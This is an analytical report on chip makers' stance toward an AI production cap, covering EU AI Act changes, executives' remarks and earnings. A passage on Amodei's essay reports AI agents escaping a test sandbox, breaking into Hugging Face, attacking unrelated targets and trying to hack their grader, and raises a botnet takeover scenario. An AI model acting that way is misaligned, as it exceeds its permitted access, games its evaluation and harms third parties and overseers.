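*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, puts the delays at 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for products. The business leaders therefore got two-thirds of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses and, if their request covered products too, half the delay they wanted for those. They got no delay for general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the duties for those models continued without interruption. ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office, the part of the Commission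 that supervises such models, was still due to gain its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026.

Lawmakers also simplified some rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission can limit a high-risk requirement where another EU product law already gives equivalent protection. Most requirements for AI in machinery will move into the separate machinery law. Employers must support the development of "AI literacy" among staff, but no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. These changes address the complaint about overlapping rules, and the machinery change could matter to a company like ASML.

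Other amendments made the Act stricter. Lawmakers banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, but exempted developers who take adequate precautions. They also extended the AI Office's exclusive supervision to more systems built on general-purpose models. The part of the Act closest to frontier risk thus remained in place and became easier to enforce in some respects.

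### Whether the appeals made a difference

The signatories of the July letter later got part of the delay they asked for, but the idea did not start with them. In early June 2025, Poland, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, suggested a pause. The Commission said the same month that it was open to one if the tools for compliance were not ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). The signatories acknowledged this in their letter, welcoming the "recent discussions" about postponement.

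Many others were asking for the same thing. Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act* describes a separate appeal by start-ups and investors a few days earlier. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* reports that Alphabet, Meta and other American companies had also pressed for a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, believe that corporate pressure shaped the Omnibus. But in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), they blame the largest technology companies, with help from the Trump administration and the European far right.

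In the regulation, EU lawmakers attributed the new dates to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national supervisory authorities. They mentioned consultations with stakeholders but neither of the appeals that Fouquet signed. The July letter may have added to the pressure, and European manufacturers were probably harder for Brussels to dismiss than Meta. No available source shows that the letter changed the outcome.

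There is even less reason to credit the May article. The Commission had proposed the December 2027 date nearly six months before it appeared, and negotiators had already been working for weeks on the deal they reached within three days of its publication.

### Why a machine maker cares about AI law

ASML does not sell AI models, and the AI Act seems to have little direct effect on its machines. The company wants to use AI to improve its lithography systems' performance, shorten research and development, and relieve engineers of repetitive work. Lawmakers have now clarified that AI used solely to optimise performance does not count as a safety component, so most of these uses would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Like any other large employer, ASML would have duties under the Act if it used AI to screen job applicants, for example.

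ASML's interest in Mistral is more direct. On 9 September 2025, about ten weeks after the letter, ASML (2025) announced that it was investing €1.3 billion in Mistral for a stake of about 11%. It led a €1.7 billion funding round that valued Mistral at nearly €12 billion, and it became the largest shareholder, according to Capital Brief's *ASML becomes biggest Mistral shareholder*. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, also took a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, which gives ASML an advisory role in Mistral's strategy and technology decisions.

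Mistral makes general-purpose models, so it would have gained directly from a delay to those rules. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed both appeals alongside Fouquet. ASML had not announced any investment in Mistral when Fouquet signed the first, and it is unclear whether the two companies were already in talks. By the second, ASML was Mistral's largest shareholder, so Fouquet's views on AI regulation may reflect that stake.

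ASML's stake in Mistral should not be given too much weight, however, because it is small beside the record €11.7 billion in sales that Euronews reported in October 2026. According to *The Mistral deal* (van Gerven, 2025), Fouquet has described the deal as a business decision, with European technological sovereignty as an "additional benefit". In ASML's *In conversation with our CEO, Christophe Fouquet*, he says the partnership will help the company improve its products and efficiency.

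The investment also gives ASML some influence over AI safety. Mistral is one of the Seoul signatories that did not publish the safety framework they had promised, and Dassen could use his seat to press for one. Doing so would require very little of ASML and would be better evidence of concern about severe risk than a general statement of principles.

ASML has a far larger interest in sales of lithography machines, but the AI Act hardly affects them. Fouquet told Reuters that AI demand would keep the chip market short of supply for "quite a while". Nearly all of that demand reaches ASML from chipmakers outside the EU. Europe's share of ASML's revenue fell to zero in 2026, according to DCD's *ASML's revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*. Even if the Act badly slowed the use of AI in Europe, ASML could probably still sell every advanced machine it could build.

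A likelier reason is that ASML does much of its own work in Europe. It is planning a large new campus in Eindhoven, and Fouquet complains that Europe makes investment too complicated. The AI Act is one of several grievances the company has there, along with permits, subsidies and other regulation.

### From the AI Act to an output cap

ASML can oppose the AI Act's timing and complexity without denying that AI is dangerous. Someone could take catastrophic risk seriously and still think the EU was wasting effort on paperwork for hiring software. ASML's own web page, *Responsible AI*, calls the company a "driving enabler" of AI and says it is "aware of potential risks". This is a very mild admission, but it shows that ASML does not officially regard AI as harmless.

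That defence is stronger for the high-risk rules than for the general-purpose ones. The business leaders could have asked to delay only the high-risk rules and left the safety duties of frontier developers in place, but they asked to delay both. The missing code gave them a respectable reason in July 2025, and the May 2026 article did not repeat the request, so it would be unfair to conclude that Fouquet opposes those duties in principle. Still, he was willing to have them delayed by two years for the sake of competitiveness.

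Some of his objections would not apply to a production cap, which could be clear and free of overlapping duties. A worldwide cap would also restrict American and Asian companies, which would address the complaint that European rules let them pull ahead.

ASML would still have a much stronger financial reason to oppose an output cap than to oppose the AI Act. The Act costs the company little, yet Fouquet has campaigned to delay and weaken it. A cap would reduce chipmakers' need for new machines, wherever their factories were. Signing an open letter takes little effort, so his two signatures don't show how hard ASML would fight a cap, but they make it unlikely that the company would volunteer to support one.

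## Executives' remarks on AI danger and slowing down

Fouquet signed both appeals before the heads of leading AI developers began asking for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly, and several rivals supported him. Chip shares fell sharply on the next trading day. Y.J. Mii of TSMC and Chey Tae-won of SK Group both spoke publicly about AI that month, but neither appears to have been replying to Amodei.

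### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. He thinks this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was an incident that July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own). The agents combined several security flaws to escape their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (夏, 2026, *【夏一新專欄】AI真的失控了嗎？*). According to Amodei, they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months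 a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access to check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

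He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability. He thought the pause that some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

Others in the industry had raised the idea before Amodei. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

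A slowdown of this kind differs from a cap on chip output. A developer could admit outside evaluators and delay its next model while buying as many chips as before, because it could use them to serve customers with its existing models. Limits on the rate of progress might reduce demand for chips, but a cap would restrict supply even if every developer wanted more. A chip executive could therefore support Amodei and still oppose a cap. Opposition to Amodei would be better evidence of an executive's view on a cap, since anyone who thinks even a slower pace is unnecessary is unlikely to accept a limit on production.

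### Supporters and opponents

Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. A Korea University professor, writing in 전자신문's *[ET시론]AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026), also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as sympathetic, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as opposed or sceptical.

Altman described two disasters to avoid. People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else. To prevent the first, he wanted safety techniques to advance faster than the models' abilities. He also said that OpenAI would not go public that year, for safety reasons, according to *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎* (樊, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

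Huang matters most of these people to the chip companies, because Nvidia's accelerators use processors made by TSMC and memory made by the Korean companies. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, he said that AI safety deserved serious attention but that no scientific evidence supported predictions of the end of civilisation. He argued that when an AI system causes an accident, engineers should find the root cause and improve testing, monitoring and outside audits instead of asking the whole industry to slow down. His support for outside audits puts him closer to Amodei's first step than the public argument suggested.

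President Trump telephoned Huang while he was on stage. According to 夏, Trump linked a slowdown to competition with China and argued that the United States could not let fear stop it from developing AI, and Huang agreed. On 14 September Trump had also attacked Amodei's essay. He called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a hoax and promised that nobody would stop the industry during his presidency. So a chip executive who endorsed the slowdown after that Monday would have been disagreeing with both Trump and Nvidia.

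Some critics doubted the AI developers' motives. Karpf, who thinks the industry should not regulate itself, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor Michael Burry wrote that large AI companies use such warnings to hold back smaller competitors. Critics would have had less reason to suspect a commercial motive if one of the four companies had called for restraint. A slowdown might preserve Anthropic's lead over its rivals, but TSMC sells to companies throughout the industry and has no lead in AI models to protect.

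### The share falls of 14 September

The essay appeared on a Saturday, so investors could not respond until Monday. 樊 estimates that chip and AI hardware companies worldwide lost more than $500 billion in market value that day.

| Company or index | Fall on 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| ASM International (chipmaking equipment) | 10% |
| BE Semiconductor (packaging equipment) | 8.2% |
| SK Hynix | 6.4% |
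| ASML | 6% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | nearly 6% |
| Micron | 5.3% |
| Samsung Electronics | 4.1% |
| Nvidia | 3.3% |

The report gives no figure for TSMC, but investors in Taiwan worried that cloud companies would build fewer data centres and that foundries and server makers would suffer in the short term, according to Newtalk新聞's *（影）《晶爆新頭殼》AI三巨頭齊呼「踩煞車」 中經院：擔憂並非毫無道理* (2026).

Besides the essay, OpenAI's decision to postpone its share sale also pushed down share prices, particularly that of SoftBank, a major OpenAI investor, which fell 11%. Charu Chanana, an investment strategist at Saxo, said that rising oil prices and bond yields had already made investors less tolerant of bad news. The falls therefore don't reliably measure how much a slowdown would cost each company.

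Shares in the three European equipment makers fell by more than Nvidia's. A chipmaker buys many of its machines to expand, so a small cut in the expected growth of chip production can cause a much larger cut in machine orders. If governments capped accelerator production at its present level, Nvidia could keep selling as many chips as before, but ASML would lose the orders that came from expansion. Samsung's smaller fall also makes sense, since it sells phones and appliances as well as memory.

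Share price falls of 4% to 6% are small beside the damage a binding limit could do, but investors may have thought a limit unlikely rather than harmless. If a strict slowdown would halve ASML's value, for example, a 6% fall would mean that investors had raised their estimate of the probability of a slowdown by 12 percentage points. If a slowdown would do less damage, a larger rise in its estimated probability could produce the same fall.

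Market analysts had expected the fall to be brief. Before trading opened, *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, said that demand for chips, energy and computing power still exceeded supply. *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026) cited unnamed chip industry sources who also expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising. Executives who shared that view had little commercial reason to argue with Amodei in public.

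### What the companies' leaders were talking about

Executives can mean very different things by "AI danger", and only some of those dangers would be a reason to make fewer chips. The table lists five remarks, in order of date, by leaders of the companies or their parent groups.

| Leader | Date and occasion | What prompted the remark | Danger discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Jae-yong, Samsung | 21 May 2024, AI Seoul Summit | Speech to government leaders | Misuse |
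| C.C. Wei, TSMC | 4 June 2026, after the shareholders' meeting | Question about whether TSMC was expanding slowly to avoid a bubble | Market bubble |
| Chey Tae-won, SK Group | 11 September 2026, forum in Ulsan | Closing session on the city's future with AI | Market bubble |
| Y.J. Mii, TSMC | 15 September 2026, student forum in Taipei | Question about using AI at work | Leaked secrets, with a hint of loss of control |
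| Chey Tae-won, SK Group | 21 September 2026, festival in Seoul | Opening speech on social problems | None, though he said that AI still needs people |

#### Leaked secrets and loss of control

Mii came closest to Amodei's concerns. He told the students that AI was like a three-year-old superman, which can be very powerful but does not know what damage it can do and cannot tell right from wrong. 凤凰网's *台积电COO：AI像三岁超人，在尖端芯片设计上不太实用* (2026) retells Bloomberg's original account in Chinese. Mii was answering a student's question about using AI at work, not Amodei's call, and he did not explain the comparison further.

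Mii spoke at the "Cross-Generational Dialogue: Questions and Answers for the AI Era" forum, in which Wei also took part, according to *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO* (Chen, 2026). Mii also discussed how far people can rely on AI for decisions and what Taiwan and the world would do without TSMC. *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii* (Chen, 2026) lists talent selection, overseas expansion and management skills as further topics. The conversation was about careers and TSMC, so it was an unlikely place to find the company's policy on frontier AI.

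Mii mainly warned that TSMC could leak or lose sensitive research data if employees used AI carelessly. As evidence of the danger, he mentioned the cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, the kind of incident that had alarmed Amodei.

Mii compared AI to a superhuman toddler to explain why TSMC keeps AI away from its own confidential data. That precaution protects TSMC but does not reduce the number of accelerators it makes for everyone else. The comparison also fairly describes what researchers mean by losing control of AI, since a superhuman toddler does harm without meaning to and an adult cannot easily stop it. If Mii thinks this is true of AI in general, he already accepts much of the argument for slowing down.

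The narrower reading is more likely. Mii said little about the wider debate over AI's danger to humanity and more about its practical limits. He thinks AI is not yet much use for developing TSMC's next manufacturing processes, A14 and A10. Problems that AI cannot solve, such as a lack of sufficiently capable equipment, are holding back those processes.

If he is right, AI will not soon speed up its own progress by designing better chip factories. But this does little to answer Amodei's worry about AI helping to build better AI. That could happen largely through better software running on existing chips.

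#### A market bubble

함 (2026), in *최태원 SK그룹 회장 “AI도 결국 돈 벌어야 한다”... 다음 과제로 ‘수익성’ 꺼냈다*, and 선 (2026), in *최태원, AI 사업화 강조···"비즈니스 모델·지속가능성 함께 고민해야*, both report that Chey made his remarks in Ulsan on 11 September. The essay appeared the next day, so he was not responding to it, though his remarks are easy to mistake for a response because the Korean press reported them on 13 September.

He argued that after putting so much energy into AI, people must find business models that let the industry earn money and pay for its own investment. He warned that the AI boom could collapse like a bubble if the industry absorbed all those resources and returned little. Amodei, by contrast, feared that AI would soon be able to do too much.

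Chey had previously named "speed, scale and safety" as the main conditions for competing in AI. Treating safety as a competitive requirement is common among businesspeople and is compatible with making as many chips as possible. It would conflict with an output cap, which gives up some speed and scale for safety.

Three months earlier, after TSMC's shareholders' meeting on 4 June, Wei had addressed speculation that the company was deliberately expanding slowly in case the AI boom collapsed. According to 高 (2026), in *魏哲家哀怨「AI會爆不早講」 曝黃仁勳答案笑翻全場*, he said he was doing all he could to supply customers, who would otherwise turn on him. He added that TSMC was not holding back expansion and would try not to become the bottleneck for AI.

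Wei also admitted how little the industry could foresee. He had once asked Huang why someone so clever had not warned him about the surge in demand, and Huang said he hadn't known either. TSMC tries to verify its customers' forecasts by asking those customers' own customers, but Wei joked that this hardly guaranteed a right answer. A company that can't reliably predict demand has a financial reason to expand carefully, whatever it thinks of AI safety.

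In principle, fear of a bubble could make a cap more attractive. 樊 quotes Chanana's warning that memory makers could face a glut if new factories, including those that Samsung and SK Hynix are planning, opened faster than demand grew. A quota would help prevent that by stopping each company from building too much in the hope that its rivals would build less. But Chey's answer to the danger was to make AI more profitable, which would increase demand for SK Hynix's memory, and he did not suggest producing less.

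#### Misuse and jobs

At the Seoul summit in 2024, Lee spoke about misuse. This is a convenient danger for a supplier to acknowledge, because responsibility falls mainly on the user or on the developer that fails to stop them. A government can respond to misuse by prosecuting criminals, restricting certain buyers or requiring better safeguards in models, without limiting total chip production. The case for a cap on chip production is stronger if the danger comes from systems that nobody can control, because choosing responsible buyers would not be enough.

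None of the executives warned of mass unemployment in these remarks. Chey came closest in Ulsan, where he said young people would need four "muscles": thinking, empathy, adaptation and physical skills. He wanted universities and companies to stop choosing people for their credentials and pay more attention to how well they understand others. This suggests he expects AI to change which workers are valuable, but he was giving advice about education, not arguing for slowing AI down.

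In Seoul ten days later, Chey opened a festival about social problems as chairman of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry. He wanted to use AI to lower the growing costs of ageing, care and climate change, for example by finding where a complicated problem begins and what to tackle first. The phrase "human-centred AI" could also mislead a reader who saw it without this context. *최태원 대한상의 회장 "AI로 사회적 비용 낮춰야…사회문제 풀면 보상 따라야* (권, 2026) reports that he added that solving problems on the ground would still require human empathy.

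So by "human-centred" he meant that AI should work alongside people who understand others. He did not mean, as an AI safety researcher might, that people must be able to correct the system or shut it down. He gave the speech nine days after Amodei's essay, but he argued for using more AI.

### Two suppliers who addressed the dispute

Two executives outside the four companies are useful for comparison because they earn money from the same boom and spoke about the dispute itself. Hock Tan runs Broadcom, an American company that designs AI chips, and T.H. Tung chairs Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer.

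Broadcom CEO Tan appeared on CNBC's *Mad Money* shortly after the company's shares fell 4.8% on 14 September. He agreed that AI use needed proper governance and safeguards, but described AI as a tool that people use, not something beyond their control. He left unchanged Broadcom's forecast of $115 billion in AI chip sales for its 2027 financial year and $230 billion for the following year, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 속도조절론 반박한 브로드컴 CEO "칩 수요 안 꺾여"*. Tan said customers were asking for more than the 2027 figure.

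Tan's forecast depends on the difference between training and inference. Developers use chips for training when they build a model, and for inference when the finished model answers questions or makes videos. Tan expects growing use of existing models to keep demand for chips high even if developers train new ones more slowly. The argument is plausible while chips are scarce, because a chip that one developer no longer needs for training can quickly be put to another use.

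But if Tan is right, a slowdown in AI development would hardly affect chip suppliers. Even warm support for Amodei from Wei or Kwak would then be weak evidence that they would accept a cap, because they could agree that their customers should be careful and still expect to sell them just as much. Tan's reason for staying calm about a slowdown would not apply to a cap, which would restrict chips for both training and inference unless its designers found a way to separate them.

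At a forum on 18 September, Tung described the danger more vividly, comparing the AI race to three sports cars speeding against each other through city streets (Liao, 2026, *AI safety debate heats up*). The comparison implies that the race endangers bystanders as well as the drivers. Tung wanted risk controls, not a halt to innovation. Amodei had also ruled out a halt, so the two men may disagree less than the article's headline suggests. If they do differ, it would be over whether the controls should limit the pace of AI development.

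Tan, Tung and Huang all accept safeguards, but the controls they describe apply to how people develop or use AI, not to how many chips a factory makes. Leaders of the four companies would probably say much the same if pressed, because this position is safe for a supplier: it acknowledges public concern without asking any customer to buy less. This is a guess, though, and Mii's superman remark shows that a less rehearsed answer can go further.

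In Taiwan, the economist Jiang Taijin, of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, said on a programme covered by Newtalk新聞 that the AI leaders' fears were not unreasonable, and he used gains in computing efficiency to illustrate how fast AI was moving. By his figures, processing one token (a small piece of text) took about 42,000 joules in 2014 and only 0.4 joules on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2024. The comparison is too rough to rely on heavily, but it suggests, awkwardly for chipmakers, that their own progress is one reason AI is advancing so quickly.

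### How to interpret silence

Fouquet, Lee Jae-yong and Kwak Noh-jung may all have commented on Amodei's essay, even though this section doesn't quote them on it. An executive with no quoted view on a slowdown may not have been asked about one, or may have answered only in a local interview, so a missing quotation doesn't mean the executive rejects the idea.

Even if executives really did say nothing, their silence would have several ordinary explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on advanced chips, and their leaders wanted a slower pace, while Huang and Trump opposed one. A supplier that took either side would annoy someone important to its business. Many listed companies also avoid discussing demand in the weeks before they publish results, and a casual remark in late September about customers buying fewer chips could have moved share prices. Executives would have had these reasons to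 keep quiet whether or not they agreed with the essay.

Tan answered within days, which shows that a chip executive could discuss the subject without serious harm. But his answer was easy to give, because he could reassure investors and support safeguards at the same time. An executive who privately favoured less production would have found it much harder to speak. Silence is therefore slightly more compatible with privately holding that view than it first seems, though silence alone is not evidence of it.

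A refusal to answer a direct question would be more informative. The October 2026 earnings calls are the best place to look for one, since analysts choose the questions. But an analyst would most likely ask whether slower AI development would reduce orders, and the answer would show what the company expects its customers to do. To learn whether the company would accept a cap, someone would have to ask what it would do if customers still wanted the chips but governments had agreed that it should not make them.

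## What the companies tell shareholders

In October 2026, a month after Amodei's essay, TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix reported record results and told investors they could not supply everything their customers wanted. TSMC and SK Hynix also said they would spend heavily to make more. These statements contain little about AI safety, but they are better evidence of what the companies intend to do than most of their leaders' speeches.

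### Liability and fixed costs

Investors can sue over misleading statements in the annual report that TSMC (2026) filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 16 April, and over misleading remarks by executives. Forecasts have more protection from such lawsuits if they carry a warning, and TSMC's head of investor relations gave one at the start of the October earnings call, according to the transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. Statements about past sales and signed contracts therefore deserve more trust than a claim about demand in 2030. The law is also little help in interpreting silence, because a company that never mentions AI safety has not said anything false about it.

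A company's spending is harder to fake than its statements. TSMC explains in its annual report for 2025 that factories are "largely fixed cost assets once they are in operation", so most of the costs remain when orders fall. It spent $13.8 billion on factories and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. Managers who expected governments to limit chip output soon would have a strong reason to delay that spending. TSMC's managers have not, which suggests they think a limit is unlikely, or that losing customers by waiting would cost more than being caught by a limit.

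### TSMC's forecasts

TSMC was already short of capacity when shareholders met on 4 June 2026. "Customer demand is so high, and we can only support so much," Wei told reporters, according to The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand would like to hike prices*. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that he called that year's growth "insane" and said chipmaking equipment was scarce too. Wei still expected supply and demand to balance eventually, because companies in the supply chain "do not want to suffer the pain for a third consecutive year".

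When a shareholder asked about raising prices, Wei said he would like to, but ruled out sudden increases of 400% like those of some memory makers. He envied their 80% gross margins but thought customers' trust mattered more, according to KrASIA's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*. If TSMC kept to that policy under a cap, it would gain less from scarcity than the memory makers would.

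Wei also said that he saw no sign that called for a slowdown in TSMC's own investment. He was not replying to Amodei, whose essay came out three months later. Asked when that spending might level off, he answered, "Honestly, I don't know," according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC chairman upbeat on growth outlook as stock surges over 150%* (2026).

TSMC and ASML have both had to raise their forecasts for 2026 since then, or since the start of the year.

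| Forecast for 2026 | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue growth in dollars | 30% (June) | about 44% (October) |
| TSMC's capital spending | $52–56 billion (June) | $60–64 billion (October) |
| ASML's sales | €34–39 billion (January) | €43–45 billion (July), with the lower end raised in October |

The revisions make the shortage more believable, because executives who wanted to exaggerate the boom would have made forecasts that were too high rather than too low. The revisions also suggest that a quota would be hard to set. If governments had based one on TSMC's own expectations in June, it might have been much stricter by October than anyone had intended.

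TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, 41% more than a year earlier, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高*. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, made up 68% of revenue, and smartphones made up 21%. Net profit was a record, but the gross margin slipped as TSMC shipped more 2-nanometre chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC was expanding.

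On the same call, Wei said that TSMC was building faster than ever, with nearly 25 projects under way around the world. It plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. It expects to spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years.

TSMC nevertheless planned to keep its total capacity in 2026 at the 2025 level of 17 to 18 million wafers, according to its annual report. It expected to ship 7% to 13% more wafers, so most of the 44% growth in revenue has to come from earning more per wafer. Capping TSMC's total wafers at the 2025 level would therefore have done little to slow the growth of AI computing. This is another reason to measure accelerators or their memory instead of total wafers.

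Wei's attitude to competitors has also changed. In June he wished Elon Musk good luck with Terafab, a planned chip factory meant to produce a million wafers a month. By October TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC ran the plant. Wei told analysts that he did not want to leave business to others and hoped to take every opportunity within reach, according to 张's transcript. He was also considering Texas for further expansion. If more of TSMC's production moves to the United States, a cap that Taiwan agrees to will cover less of it.

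TSMC makes the clearest statement of principle in its *Business Report* (2026), presented at the June meeting. As a foundry, it wrote, its "biggest responsibility is to support our customers" with advanced technology and the necessary capacity. Complying with a cap on chip supply would mean failing in that responsibility as TSMC describes it. Many companies write something similar, however, so it would be unfair to treat the statement as a considered view of AI danger.

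### ASML's supply until 2028

ASML (2026) reported sales of €32.7 billion in 2025. By July it expected to sell at least €43 billion in 2026, almost a third more. Sales in the first three quarters of 2026 were about €29.8 billion, so ASML needs more than €13 billion in the fourth quarter to reach that minimum, well above October's record of €11.7 billion.

ASML expects customers to want more machines in 2027 and 2028 than it plans to build, Euronews reported on 14 October. This shortage is a forecast, and customers can change their minds. ASML did not say it was sold out, meaning that it had firm buyers for everything it will make.

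During the shortage, a cap on equipment set at ASML's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would cost the company almost nothing and would not slow anything, because ASML does not expect to build more machines than that anyway. A cap would start to matter only if it were lower than the plan or lasted after ASML had expanded.

### SK Hynix's long-term contracts

SK Hynix's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was 104.6 trillion won, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Its operating profit was 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion), or 80% of revenue, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). That profit was more than three times what Samsung's chip division earned in all of 2025.

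On 28 October SK Hynix said that all the DRAM and HBM it could make until 2029 was "effectively sold out". It has signed long-term contracts with 14 major customers, including the largest cloud companies, for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The claim also depends on orders that customers were still negotiating, as 권 and 박 (2026) explain in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

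The contracts usually last five years, and some customers have asked for longer. Prices can move with the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits so that their plans become orders. SK Hynix intends to keep a similar share of its capacity under contract and use the rest flexibly as the market changes, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판* (박, 2026). The expectation of a shortage until 2029 therefore rests partly on contracts and partly on a sales forecast based on specific purchase plans.

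董 (2026) reported in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as SK Hynix could supply. The company expects the shortage to continue until 2030, much longer than Wei's remark about a third painful year suggests. Its chief financial officer forecast that cloud companies would increase capital spending by more than 60% in 2027. SK Hynix will also invest significantly more that year in advanced equipment and its first factory in Yongin, south of Seoul.

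Analysts on the call were worried that some customers were switching from 12-layer HBM stacks to eight-layer ones. SK Hynix replied that these customers were spreading a limited supply of memory across more accelerators. Accelerator designers could respond to a cap on memory in the same way. The cap would still limit the total memory in AI systems, but manufacturers could make more accelerators than the people who designed the cap expected.

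SK Hynix has also planned for the risk of having too much capacity. It will put up the frames of its new factories early, but open the clean rooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made) in stages and install equipment according to demand. It also argued that more factories do not automatically mean more supply, because advanced memory takes more resources to make. These arguments are aimed at investors who fear a glut, but building in stages does leave SK Hynix some freedom to stop partway.

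### The investment plans of 29 June

On 29 June 2026 SK and Samsung announced far larger plans at a public briefing in South Korea's presidential compound. SK promised to invest 2,100 trillion won (about $1.6 trillion) in South Korea, with 1,000 trillion for AI data centres and 1,100 trillion for expanding the supply of chips, including 400 trillion for a new manufacturing base in the southwest. Lee Jae-yong announced 2,655 trillion won (about $2 trillion) for Samsung, according to *최태원 "2100조 투자, 나도 정상인가 싶었다…AI가 돈의 개념 바꿔* (권, 2026).

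권 gives no end date for either plan, so the totals cannot be converted into annual spending. They must cover many years, since TSMC would need about 13 years at its 2026 rate of investment to spend as much as SK has promised for chips. 권 also does not divide Samsung's 2,655 trillion won among its businesses, so the whole amount should not be treated as spending on memory and processors.

SK's plan also depends heavily on the shortage. SK Hynix would earn 1,100 trillion won in operating profit in a little over three years at its latest quarterly rate, compared with about 24 years at the rate of a year earlier. If memory prices fell back even halfway, SK would have to borrow much more, find partners or build more slowly.

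The setting is another reason to treat these totals with caution. A business leader who announces an investment beside the president has a strong incentive to choose a large number, and neither shareholders nor the government can easily force the company to spend it. The totals are much weaker evidence than a factory under construction or a contract with a deposit. They do show that both groups wanted the government to expect enormous growth from them.

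In a lecture at Seoul National University on 5 November, Chey said that even while announcing the plan he had wondered whether the figure was normal. He recalled that Samsung had then given a bigger number. He said investment in major infrastructure such as power grids and motorways used to be around 1% of GDP, whereas investment in AI had reached 3.8%.

He worried most about whether such spending could last. He expected AI to keep advancing and companies to keep investing, but thought a worse economy could make the current pace impossible to sustain. As in Ulsan, he also questioned whether the money would produce enough profit. SK Hynix's shares fell by more than 9% that day. Chey blamed nervous investors, who he thought had overreacted to the American midterm elections although no policy had changed. A week earlier, Kwak had said SK Hynix was no longer considering listing its storage subsidiary,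 Solidigm, on the stock market, partly because markets were so volatile.

Chey nevertheless defended the plan. He said the United States and China were spending vast sums, and South Korea would have "no way to keep up" unless its companies bet on the same scale. He doubts that the spending is sustainable but thinks that stopping while others continue would be worse.

In principle, an output cap could appeal to someone in that position, because his competitors would have to stop too. Of all these statements, Chey's remark comes closest to an argument for a cap. But he did not argue for one, and he was worried about returns on investment, not about what AI might do. A cap that only preserved the current order would also leave South Korea behind the United States and China, which he was trying to avoid.

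### What TSMC counts as a risk

TSMC's annual report for 2025 discusses at some length how falling demand for AI could harm the business. TSMC says its sales could vary significantly if its customers' growth, "particularly in the AI sector, is volatile or not sustainable". Its ten largest customers brought in 78% of revenue in 2025, up from 70% two years earlier, so a change of plan by a few of them would greatly affect its revenue. If TSMC builds factories for demand that "does not materialize", it will still have to pay for them.

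The companies give even more attention to export rules. TSMC warns that controls could stop it from supplying certain customers, reduce those customers' demand or change the industry's supply chains. It cannot be sure that the United States will renew the annual licence that lets American equipment reach its factory in Nanjing.

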